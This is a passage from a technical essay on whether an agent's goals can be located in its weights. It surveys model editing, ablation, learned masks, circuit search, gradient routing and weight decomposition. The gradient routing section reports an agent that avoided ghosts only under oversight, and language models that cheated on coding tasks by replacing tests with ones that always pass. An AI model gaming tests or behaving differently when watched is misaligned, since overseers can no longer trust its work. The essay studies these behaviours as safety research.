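Work on facts in language models had already shown that a successful edit can be poor evidence about where a model stores something. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gives correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, the noise cut the probability that the model would place the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations at one group of layers at a time. If this brings the answer back, those activations carry information about the fact.

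The researchers next tried to overwrite each fact by editing one layer's weights with a method called ROME. They measured success as

$$\frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing identified the best place to edit, success should have been higher at layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across the layers they tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

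ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation to explain. Its average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has accumulated in others, and conclude that finding where a model carries a fact is a different problem from finding where to change it.

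A goal graft could work in the same way. The agent in the earlier example predicts outcomes and weighs cows at 1 and coal at 0.2. Adding 1 to its final score for mining would make it mine in that example, even though the weights that evaluate outcomes haven't changed. Someone who found this edit by fine-tuning and called the edited weights the agent's goal weights would be wrong, because the edit only overrides the agent's evaluation of outcomes.

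Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended this criticism with a test that could also be applied to a graft. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. They used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and worked far better than the same kind of edit to random heads. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads encoded truthfulness.

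The advantage disappeared when the researchers used training to find the best edit at each location. Random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the chosen set, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked just as well, although probes could not predict truthfulness from any of the five with high accuracy. A small edit with a large effect may therefore be one of many that would work.

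Later work suggests that location matters more when the aim is to remove information permanently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits were more robust when they targeted the parts of a model that look up a fact than when they targeted the parts that turn it into an answer. Edits to the latter can fail when a question is asked in a different format, because the model can still access the fact another way.

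In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise details about invented people, such as phone numbers, and let those details update only preselected weights, so they knew where the information was stored. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers well but mostly missed these weights, and attacks could bring the information back. A simple method aimed at the preselected weights erased the details much more reliably. This suggests that changing any of many different sets of weights may easily make an agent pursue a new goal, but that removing its old goal may require finding the weights that produce it.

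### When a weight edit writes an activation

Some small weight changes do the same thing as adding a direction to the activations. A popular fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original weight matrix W alone and trains a small addition called an adapter. The simplest version, a rank-one adapter, consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. As Wang and Veitch show, when the layer receives activations o, its output becomes

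$$(W + b a^{\top})\,o = Wo + (a \cdot o)\,b$$

The adapter adds the direction b, with a strength that depends on the input. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. Wang and Veitch used such adapters to make their model more truthful. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report that rank-one adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning.

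In an agent, b might be a direction that represents "the goal is coal" in later layers. If a · o is always 1, the adapter switches that goal on permanently. If a · o is 1 only when coal is in view, the agent acts as if coal were its goal only in those scenes. In both cases, the edit can correctly be described as a weight change or as steering. The adapter could instead add directly to the score for mining, with no goal variable involved, so we can't tell from its small size which of these it does.

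This makes it harder to conclude from Bush's two experiments that the agent's goals are in its weights. He failed to redirect the agent by steering its activations and succeeded by changing its weights, but the grafts may have worked by changing activations along directions that his probes never found. A graft that changes only the weights feeding into one neuron is a rank-one change, since it can only raise or lower that neuron's input. A graft of 25,000 weights spread across the network need not be so simple. The sparse changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found in language models were nearly full rank, so they could affect almost every direction within each matrix.

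One test would be to replace the graft in each matrix with its best rank-one approximation and see whether the agent still pursues the new goal. Another would be to record how the graft changes the activations, average that change over many scenes, and add the average to the original agent's activations. If this also redirected the agent, the average change would be the steering direction that probing missed. If not, the graft might still work by changing the activations in different directions in different scenes.

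### Controls that would narrow the explanations

The simplest control is to continue training the agent on the ordinary Craftax reward, with the same penalty and number of steps as before. Any weights that change in this run can't reflect a new goal. If many of them are also on the list for killing cows, researchers could leave them out of the cow graft and see how much of its effect remains. They could also graft the weights from the control run alone. If that increased the number of cows killed, part of the original effect was probably a general improvement in play. Researchers also need to check how large the changes are, because ranking always produces a list of 25,000 weights, even if training barely changed them.

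Random rewards would give a better estimate of how much overlap to expect. One version would award points by coin toss, so the agent would have nothing to learn and its weights would change only because of noise. Another would assign each type of event a random but fixed number of points, which would give the agent something to learn but no familiar task. For a pair of runs, the overlap between one of these runs and a cow run would replace the 0.5 percent figure. For five runs, researchers should compare five cow runs with sets of five runs in which every run uses a different reward.

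To separate skill from preference, researchers could train the agent on an old goal that now requires a new skill. They might reward the agent for killing cows until its performance stops improving, then swap the controls for moving left and right and continue training. The agent would have to relearn how to reach a cow, but the reward for killing one would be the same. The weights that change after the swap belong to the skill of reaching cows, or at least to adapting to new controls. If the original cow graft consists largely of these weights, it would be misleading to call them goal weights.

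Wang and Veitch's results suggest a further control, fine-tuning only a random set of 25,000 weights on the new reward. If the agent does as well as with the most-changed weights, the location of Bush's grafts matters little. If it does much worse, the most-changed weights are at least unusually good places to make the change.

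## Finding weights by ablation, learned masks and controlled training

Bush's grafts tested whether a set of weights is sufficient to redirect an agent, given the rest of its network. To test whether an agent needs those weights, a researcher has to remove them from an agent that already pursues the goal. The results can differ. The weights that let an agent see are necessary for mining coal, but copying them into an agent that ignores coal would not make it mine coal. A link from coal to mining may be sufficient but unnecessary, because another link has the same effect.

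Removal usually means setting weights to zero, but in a fine-tuned agent it is less disruptive to return them to their values from before fine-tuning. A researcher could do this to the most-changed weights of the agent that Bush retrained to hunt cows, keeping all the other changes. If the agent still hunted as well as before, the smaller changes would be enough without the largest ones.

### Double dissociation

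Suppose an agent normally kills 10 cows and gathers 10 pieces of coal per episode, and a researcher has found a candidate set of weights for each goal. Removing each set in turn might give these invented results:

| Weights removed | Cows killed | Coal gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Cow set | 2 | 9 |
| Coal set | 9 | 2 |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The top row alone would be weak evidence, because cows move and coal doesn't, so any damage might impair hunting first. The bottom row rules that out, because there the damage ruins mining but spares hunting.

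Several things can hide or imitate the pattern. If the agent has a backup circuit for hunting, as the maze agent had for tracking cheese, it may still kill 9 cows after the cow set is removed. If both sets include weights for walking, each removal may cut both returns to 3, which would look like a common evaluator for the two goals. Zeroing a weight can also do damage unrelated to what the weight contributes. If a weight normally adds about 5 to a neuron's input, zeroing it may push the neuron far outside its usual range and disrupt every later layer.

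*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) controls for some of this. The researchers damaged the same number of neurons in one of two subnetworks and compared runs with the same random seed and training history. They reinitialised the neurons in a way that preserved their overall statistics, rather than zeroing them.

Even a clean double dissociation doesn't show what the weights compute, because removing a cow detector or removing a preference for cows would produce the same results in the top row of the table.

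### Learning which weights to keep

A network has far too many combinations of weights to remove each one and test the result. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used gradient descent to choose the weights instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network normally, then freeze its weights.
2. Pick a target task, such as one of several things the network can do.
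3. Give each weight $w_i$ a number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it, $p_i = \sigma(l_i)$. Start every probability at 0.9.
4. Draw a random mask, in which $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and run the network with the weights $w_i b_i$.
5. Adjust the $l_i$ to reduce the loss on the target task plus a sparsity penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, then keep the weights with $p_i$ above 0.5 and set the rest to zero.

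Step 5 needs a gradient, and a mask that jumps between 0 and 1 doesn't have one. The method therefore computes a smooth version of each random draw,

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and τ controls the smoothness. It rounds $s_i$ to get $b_i$ when running the network, but uses the gradient of $s_i$ when adjusting $l_i$. Leaving the masks fractional would be simpler, but it would let training rescale the weights and perhaps build a function that the original network never had.

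If dropping a weight would raise the loss by B, and nothing else changes, the effects of the loss and the penalty on $l_i$ balance when $p_i(1-p_i)B = \alpha$. Since $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most 0.25, the weight survives only if B is greater than 4α.

If two links do exactly the same job, dropping either doesn't affect performance while the other remains. The penalty therefore lowers the probability of keeping each until there is a real risk of dropping both. Training then tends to keep one and drop the other. So the mask, like a graft, is one sufficient set of weights, and there may be others.

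### Specialised parts that the network does not reuse

Csordás and his co-authors inverted their masks to test whether the selected weights were necessary, removing those weights and keeping all the others. In one experiment, networks received four two-digit numbers a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, each modulo 100. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs, in percent, for a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A random guess would be right 1 percent of the time.

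| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a double dissociation in a real network, and in the LSTM it is almost perfect. Yet both sets of weights do addition, which the networks had learned twice, once for each pair of inputs and outputs. If an agent had separate weights for cows and coal, this might likewise be because cows and coal reach the network through different inputs and call for different actions.

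The researchers also trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs, which both operations used, and fewer in between. With only the weights for one operation left, the feedforward network tended to perform that operation whatever the extra input specified. The extra input works like a goal variable, so someone who saw only the masked network might conclude that its goal was in the weights, when the full network takes its goal from that input.

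Csordás and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks develop specialised parts but rarely reuse them. They found the same thing in a network that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained the network on every kind of command, then trained a mask on examples that left out combinations containing "jump". The masked network did badly on those combinations, and the mask had removed nearly half the weights leading to the "jump" output. The researchers inferred that the network had stored patterns for particular combinations instead of one general rule. I find this suggestive but not conclusive, because a trained mask might also turn a general rule into a narrow one by removing weights that its examples don't use.

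### Masks on a network that scores actions for a goal

Researchers have since applied learned masks to other kinds of network. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses a related method called subnetwork probing, which penalises the number of non-zero mask entries. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) applies masks to an agent that computes goal-conditioned action values.

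Liu and colleagues studied agents that had to find an object of a specified colour in a grid world, or a specified species in an underwater simulator. Each possible target had its own input, set to 1 for the current target and 0 for the rest. For each target, they trained a mask to reproduce the frozen network's Q-values, with a penalty on the number of weights kept. Only about 1.5 percent of the weights distinguished one task from another, and roughly 85 percent of those connected the target inputs to the first hidden layer.

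The 85 percent figure follows largely from the setup, so it is weak evidence for a shared scorer that reads the goal. When the target is red, the inputs for the other colours are all 0. The weights attached to those inputs contribute nothing, so the penalty should remove them. Each target's input weights will then appear only in that target's mask, however the rest of the network works.

The remaining differences amounted to only about 0.2 percent of the network, which is more informative because separate evaluators for each target should have produced many more. However, the masks removed only about 13 percent of the weights in the grid world and 33 percent in the simulator, so the shared weights may include many that no task needs. In the simulator, the full network also played suboptimally and performed about equally on every task, which leaves less specialisation for a mask to reveal.

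*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that learned masks are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation, in which researchers remove the most disruptive combination of supposedly unneeded parts. Suppose two weights add 3 and −3 to the score for mining. The mask omits both because removing them together changes nothing, but removing only one changes the agent's choice. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a part is unimportant for an input only if researchers can remove any amount of it, alone or together with any other unimportant parts, without changing the output.

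### Removing one goal and keeping the skills

Csordás and his co-authors came close to a method for removing a goal when they studied networks that sort images into ten classes. They trained a mask on nine classes, and the penalty removed weights that only the tenth class needed. They kept the tenth class's connections to the output, so that losing them could not explain a drop in its accuracy. Accuracy on the tenth class still dropped sharply, with little effect on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, for example, the network classified more aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

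For an agent, the equivalent would be to train a mask on every reward except the one for killing cows. But the penalty would then remove the skills that only hunting needs along with the preference for cows. A more precise approach would sort scenes into two kinds. In the "keep" scenes, the masked agent should act like the original. These would include mining, fighting zombies and killing a cow that blocks the only path to some coal. In the "conflict" scenes, a cow and some coal are both within reach, and the masked agent should leave the cow alone. The training loss could be

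$$L = \mathbb{E}_{keep}\big[\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_m)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{conflict}\big[\pi_m(\text{hunt})\big] + \alpha \sum_i (1-p_i)$$

where π is the original policy and $\pi_m$ the masked one. The first term measures how far their action probabilities differ, the second is the probability of hunting when there is an alternative, and the third penalises each weight removed. This reverses the usual penalty, because the aim is to find the smallest set of weights whose removal gets rid of the preference.

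The blocked path is the most important scene to include, because without it the easiest mask to learn might be one that stops the agent from seeing cows. The researcher should then test the result in new scenes and try using a mask to give the agent a goal it never had. If that works equally well, the method can create preferences by deleting weights, so its success with cows would be poor evidence that it had found an existing preference.

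*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) uses a simpler rule, keeping every weight that matters for any of the selected tasks and removing the rest. Its mathematical argument guarantees the same decisions only if the mask introduces errors smaller than the original network's distance from its decision threshold. In an agent, even a small error could change the choice between two actions with nearly equal scores.

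### Automated circuit search

Most automated searches look for connections between components of a transformer rather than for individual weights. They compare a "clean" input that elicits some behaviour with a "corrupted" one that doesn't. The search replaces the signal a connection carries on the clean input with the one it carried on the corrupted input, and leaves the connection out of the circuit if the output barely changes. ACDC, a widely used method, tests connections one by one in this way.

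Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to do the searching. The network under study was GPT-2 small, a language model with about 32,000 connections between its components. The agent started from the 3,000 connections that a faster method rated most important, then removed them in batches until it chose to stop. Its reward was higher for smaller circuits, with a heavy penalty if the circuit's faithfulness fell below a target. Faithfulness is

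$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{cut}}$$

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's, and $\text{KL}_{cut}$ is the same measure with every connection cut. A perfect match scores 1.

After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found circuits for seven new ones without further training. For the six whose components earlier researchers had identified by hand, it recovered most or all of those components. Removing each circuit from the full model reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviours depended on at least some of the removed connections. Random circuits of the same size scored 0, but this is a weak comparison because a few hundred random connections may not form a working path through the model. The tests measured only the target behaviour, so they don't show whether removing a circuit left other behaviours intact.

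Khadka acknowledges that the method is not the best at finding small circuits. ACDC found smaller ones for nine of ten behaviours. For choosing between "he" and "she", for example, ACDC's circuit had 67 connections and the agent's had 390, although ACDC ran the model 4,155 times and the agent ran it 2,422 times. The agent's count excludes about 600,000 runs for its original training and about 40,000 more to adapt it to each new behaviour. Khadka also excluded one well-known behaviour because a faithful circuit for it needed around 16,000 candidate connections. A goal spread across many reflexes might cause the same difficulty.

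Goals stored in weights would cause another problem for this kind of search. If the agent has the same goal for every input, no corrupted input can change that goal, so overwriting signals would show only how the agent perceives the scene. Researchers could instead run two versions of the agent, such as Bush's original and his cow hunter, on the same scene and copy signals from one into the other.

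### Blinding a CoinRun agent to chosen hazards

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) removed selected weights from a game-playing agent and counted the resulting failures. They trained the agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, using a single network for both the action scores and the critic's value estimate. They then searched the middle convolutional layer for activation patterns that affected the value estimate, and found ones for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving in each direction.

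If v is the direction in the activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes it and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Hilton and colleagues built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the layer no longer received that signal. Each direction consisted mostly of a single channel, so the edit was close to zeroing all the weights that read that channel. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

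| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits targeting buzzsaws and enemies moving left show a clear double dissociation, since each raised failures from its own target but not from the other. The researchers report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but the enemy edit also raised failures from enemies moving right about eightfold, far too large an increase to be chance. Enemies can change direction, so the agent may have missed some of them earlier, while they were moving left.

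The buzzsaw edit increased failures by only 39 percent as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure could raise this to only about 50 percent before it harmed other abilities. The researchers concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, an example of the backup problem in a real agent.

These edits changed what the agent could detect. It presumably still avoided buzzsaws whenever its remaining detectors detected them, so the double dissociation between the two hazards probably comes from a change in perception rather than in what the agent prefers to avoid.

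### Choosing the location during training

In all of these experiments, nobody knew beforehand where the right weights were, so a search could return a plausible but wrong set without anyone noticing. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoided the search by deciding during training which parts of the network would learn from which data. For a layer with activations h, they used

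$$x = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(h)$$

where the mask m depends on the training example. The stop function passes its input on unchanged but blocks the gradient. The layer's output is therefore always h, but where m is 0, the weights that produced h don't learn from that example through this layer.

They tried this on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid with two kinds of target square, called DIAMOND and GHOST. They wanted the agent to go only to diamonds, but in many episodes the training process had no information about which kind of square the agent had reached. The agent's observations showed which squares were under oversight. Its network contained two "expert" subnetworks, one for each kind of square, and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the agent reached a square under oversight, training updated only the expert for that kind of square and adjusted the gate to favour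 it. In the other episodes, training updated the whole network as usual.

After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With 5 percent oversight, it did about as well as the comparison methods with six times as much. One of these methods penalised the agent whenever it was seen reaching a ghost, and the agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and go to nearby ones otherwise. The routed experts also worked on squares without oversight, although most of the data from those squares had not been routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once an expert has learned something useful from labelled data, it also handles similar unlabelled cases, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

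This agent's goal variable is built in by design. It is the gate, an activation that determines which expert controls the agent, and setting it to select one expert redirects the agent. Each expert also stores its own way of reaching its target, which might be an evaluation or a set of reflexes.

Later work has applied the idea to larger models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the gradients of the weights themselves, because the earlier method still let restricted data update some weights outside the chosen region. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to chosen weights and then zeroed them. Retraining the model to its baseline performance took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a conventional unlearning method. Among separate models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the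 larger ones had less leakage into other weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses similar gradient masks to move hazardous knowledge in an existing model into experts that developers can remove.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extended gradient routing to reinforcement learning in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, GRAFT, doesn't involve the grafting that Bush used. In one task, a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code but could cheat, for instance by replacing the test with one that always passed. An automated monitor caught only test replacement. When it caught an attempt, training on that attempt updated only a removable set of added weights.

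The model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of attempts with those weights in place. After they were removed, it hardly cheated and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Ward and colleagues also trained a version without routing and removed the same added weights. That version still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts, so the result depended on what the weights had learned and not just on removing them. Other kinds of cheating never became common during training on this task, so the researchers couldn't use it to test whether routing also captures behaviour the monitor misses. In some smaller tasks, the model did learn undetected forms of cheating, and removing the added weights suppressed those too. The researchers warn that useful skills can end up in the removable weights, and that the method fails if what the model learns from detected cheating doesn't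 carry over to the undetected kind.

### Scoring search methods against a known location

Routed networks could also be used to test search methods, much as *LACUNA* did for memorised facts. A researcher could run a search method on the grid-world agent, without giving it the boundary between the experts, to find the weights responsible for going to ghosts. Suppose the ghost expert has 1,000 weights and the method returns 800, of which 600 belong to the expert. Then 75 percent of the returned weights are correct, and the method has found 60 percent of the expert. If the expert makes up 40 percent of the network, about 40 percent of randomly chosen weights would be correct. The same test would work for lists of most-changed weights, learned masks and automated circuit searches.

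A good score would still not show that a method can find an evaluation. Each expert learns how to reach its target as well as whether to go there, so a method could succeed by finding navigation skills. Researchers could build a better benchmark by first training an agent to navigate and handle objects, then freezing those weights. They could then train the agent on two new rewards, confining what it learns from each to a separate small set of weights. They would need to check for leakage by removing each set and testing whether the matching preference disappeared while the skills and the other preference survived.

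## Decomposing weight matrices into readable parts

Fine-tuning, ablation and learned masks all start from a behaviour that a researcher has chosen, such as hunting cows, so they can miss a goal nobody thought to test for. The weights contain everything an agent has learned, including preferences it shows only in rare situations. Reading them directly could reveal such a goal, but a single weight usually means little by itself, so researchers first have to break the weight matrices into parts they can interpret.

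### Multiplying weights along a path

The first toy agent in this account scored mining as 2c and drinking as w, where c marks coal in reach and w marks water. A network could compute the same scores through two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = c + w, \quad h_2 = c - w, \qquad z_{mine} = h_1 + h_2, \quad z_{drink} = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_2$$

Someone reading these weights one at a time might conclude that water makes the agent mine, because w raises h₁ and h₁ raises the score for mining. But w also lowers h₂, which cancels the effect. To find the net effect, we multiply the weights along each path from an input to an action and add up the paths. From water to mining this gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and from coal to mining it gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Multiplying the two weight matrices does this for every input and action at once:

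$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Infinitely many pairs of matrices have this product, so the individual weights partly reflect an arbitrary choice of hidden neurons.

The calculation fails if the hidden neurons use ReLU. With only water in reach, h₂ would be −1, but ReLU changes it to 0. Mining then scores 1 and drinking 0.5, so the agent mines where there is no coal, even though the path product from water to mining is zero. Path products are exact only where there is no nonlinearity between the layers, as in the Sokoban agent's encoder, where researchers could merge the layers into single kernels.

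Transformers offer more of these direct paths, because each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. In 2023, Joseph Bloom used this property to study a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded play to choose actions based on its observations and a target return. The target return acts somewhat like a goal variable, since changing it changes the behaviour without changing the weights, but it specifies how well the network should do rather than what it should pursue.

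Suppose the network turns a requested return R into R times a fixed vector e, and the output layer scores action a by taking the dot product of a vector $u_a$ with the sum of this vector and the other components' outputs. Ignoring normalisation, the direct path from the request to the action adds $R\,(u_a \cdot e)$ to the action's logit in every state. This can make the agent more likely to move forward when R is high, but to make it move forward only when the way is clear, the network has to combine the request with the observation.

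Bloom's one-layer network, trained in a grid world with moving obstacles, learned several behaviours that depended on both the requested return and the observation, and he could trace some of them to particular components. The observations encoded object types as numbers on a single scale instead of as separate on-off inputs, which strongly affected what the network learned. Deeper networks are much harder to read this way because the number of paths multiplies with each layer. A four-layer transformer with six attention heads per layer has 7⁴, or 2,401, paths through attention alone, counting the option of skipping each layer.

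### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer combines its inputs by multiplication, which makes the combination easier to read. It computes two weighted sums for each hidden neuron and multiplies them, with no relu. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how to analyse such layers from their weights. If neuron i computes $(p_i \cdot x)(q_i \cdot x)$ and contributes to action a with weight $u_{a,i}$, the action's score is

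$$z_a = \sum_i u_{a,i}\,(p_i \cdot x)(q_i \cdot x) = x^{\top} B_a x, \qquad B_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i u_{a,i}\,(p_i q_i^{\top} + q_i p_i^{\top})$$

The matrix $B_a$ describes everything the layer does to that score, for every possible input. If x consists of a description of the state s followed by a description of the goal g, the matrix divides into blocks:

$$z_a = s^{\top}B_{ss}\,s + 2\,s^{\top}B_{sg}\,g + g^{\top}B_{gg}\,g$$

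The first term depends only on the state, so it can represent fixed preferences and habits. For a given goal, the last term changes the score by the same amount in every state. Only the off-diagonal block $B_{sg}$ lets the goal change how the score depends on the state. For example, if the score for mining is $2\,c\,g_{coal}$, where $c$ represents coal in reach, this block has a 1 in the entry that pairs $c$ with $g_{coal}$ and zeros elsewhere.

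A large off-diagonal block would be good evidence that the agent reads a goal variable. But a goal variable may only switch reflexes on and off, so the researcher would still have to check whether the entries of s represent the scene or predicted outcomes. An agent whose goal is entirely in its weights has no g, so its fixed preference would be somewhere in $B_{ss}$, mixed with its other information about the state.

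To find the main patterns in $B_a$, Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors:

$$x^{\top}B_a x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each $f_i$ is a pattern in the input, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly it raises or lowers the score. A few patterns often account for most of what a layer does. But in the mining example, the split gives

$$2\,c\,g_{coal} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + g_{coal})^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(c - g_{coal})^2$$

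On its own, the positive pattern responds to coal in reach even when coal isn't the goal, and the negative pattern cancels that response. A goal-state interaction therefore tends to appear as a pair of patterns, and researchers have to either interpret the two together or analyse the off-diagonal block directly.

#### Maze agents

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* extends the method to agents that see images. It replaces the ReLU steps in a convolutional network with products of filters, which makes the network more readable. Agents trained with this design on four video games matched ordinary agents and sometimes did better.

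In a maze-solving agent, the final layer's matrix for each action had many nonzero eigenvalues, one of them very large and positive. The agent still solved nearly every maze when only the top eigenvector for each action was kept. Each action's score then depends on how strongly a single pattern appears in the layer below. This last step is simple, but earlier layers could produce the pattern by comparing routes or by reacting to the nearest junction.

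The researchers also found that keeping two patterns for each convolutional channel preserved full performance. This was bound to happen, because a channel that multiplies two filters has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two patterns removes nothing. In the more informative test, which kept only one pattern per channel, the agent still solved mazes but took longer and made some wrong moves.

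The researchers next looked for the patterns behind a probe that detects cheese at one square. The probe was not simple, since it took 16 components to explain 90 percent of the variation in its weights. For the largest component, one pattern responded most strongly to cheese but also to other things, and a negative pattern reduced the response to those other things. They had trouble interpreting the patterns from weights alone, and the images that activated the patterns most strongly usually did not help.

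This agent has one goal and no goal input, so it has no off-diagonal block to inspect. Training a bilinear agent on several goals, with the current goal as an input, would create such a block. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) comes close to this design by computing goal-conditioned values as a dot product of f(s, a) and φ(s, g). The dot product is where information about actions and goals is combined, but f and φ are ordinary deep networks that would still need to be interpreted.

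### Splitting an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition works on networks that were not designed to be readable. It writes a network's weights as a sum of parts and looks for parts of which each input needs only a few. In the attribution-based version that Dan Braun and colleagues published in 2025, every part was as large as the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* made the parts much smaller by splitting each weight matrix separately:

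$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $v_c$ and multiplies $u_c$ by the result. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a part has 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million in the matrix. There can be more parts than rows or columns, which matters because a layer may hold more mechanisms than it has neurons.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used a related method to recover known structure in a toy network. The method split the network into ten parts, each strongly corresponding to one input. Multiplying weights along a path through each part gave estimates that matched the network's true coefficients with an r² of 0.92.

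#### How the 2026 method finds the parts

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators applied the idea to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations and output.
2. Have a second network estimate each part's importance $g_c$ at each position in the text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
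3. Multiply each part by $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, with $r_c$ between 0 and 1. A part with importance 0.2 may therefore keep anything from 20 to 100 percent of its strength.
4. Run the model with these weakened parts and measure how far its output has moved.
5. Adjust the parts and the importance network to reduce the overall loss.

The stochastic version draws each $r_c$ at random. The 2026 version does this too, but it also uses gradient ascent to find the values that do the most damage. The full loss is

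$$L = \beta_1 L_{adversarial} + \beta_2 L_{random} + \beta_3 L_{importance} + \beta_4 L_{frequency} + \beta_5 L_{remainder}$$

The first two terms penalise changes in the output. The importance term adds up $|g_c|^p$. As $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, this total becomes more like a count of the parts in use. The last term keeps the sum of the parts close to the original weights.

The frequency term discourages parts that perform several functions. A part needed at n positions in a batch adds an amount proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$ to the penalty. For a part needed at 1,000 positions, that expression is about 9,967, while for two parts needed at 500 positions each, it totals about 8,969. Splitting the part therefore lowers the penalty, provided the model can use one half without the other.

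Varying the masks is important for the question of goals because, without it, a decomposition could contain a separate part for every training input, with all the other parts treated as unimportant on that input. Such a decomposition would reproduce every output but make any network, even one that evaluates actions, look like a long list of reflexes. When the masks vary, the parts treated as unimportant are often partly on, so these artificial parts would disrupt one another's outputs.

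#### Results in a language model

The model had four layers and 67 million weights. The researchers allowed 38,912 parts, and the model used about 10,000 of them, averaging 205 at each position. In a separate test, the number of parts in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 when the method was allowed between half and four times as many parts. This is encouraging because a method that merely memorised inputs should have used the extra parts.

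The parts do not reproduce the model perfectly. Its loss on new text was 2.71, and the sum of all the parts scored 2.72. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8 percent of its training. Searching harder for damaging masks did much more harm:

| Steps of search for a damaging mask | Change in output (KL divergence) |
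|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
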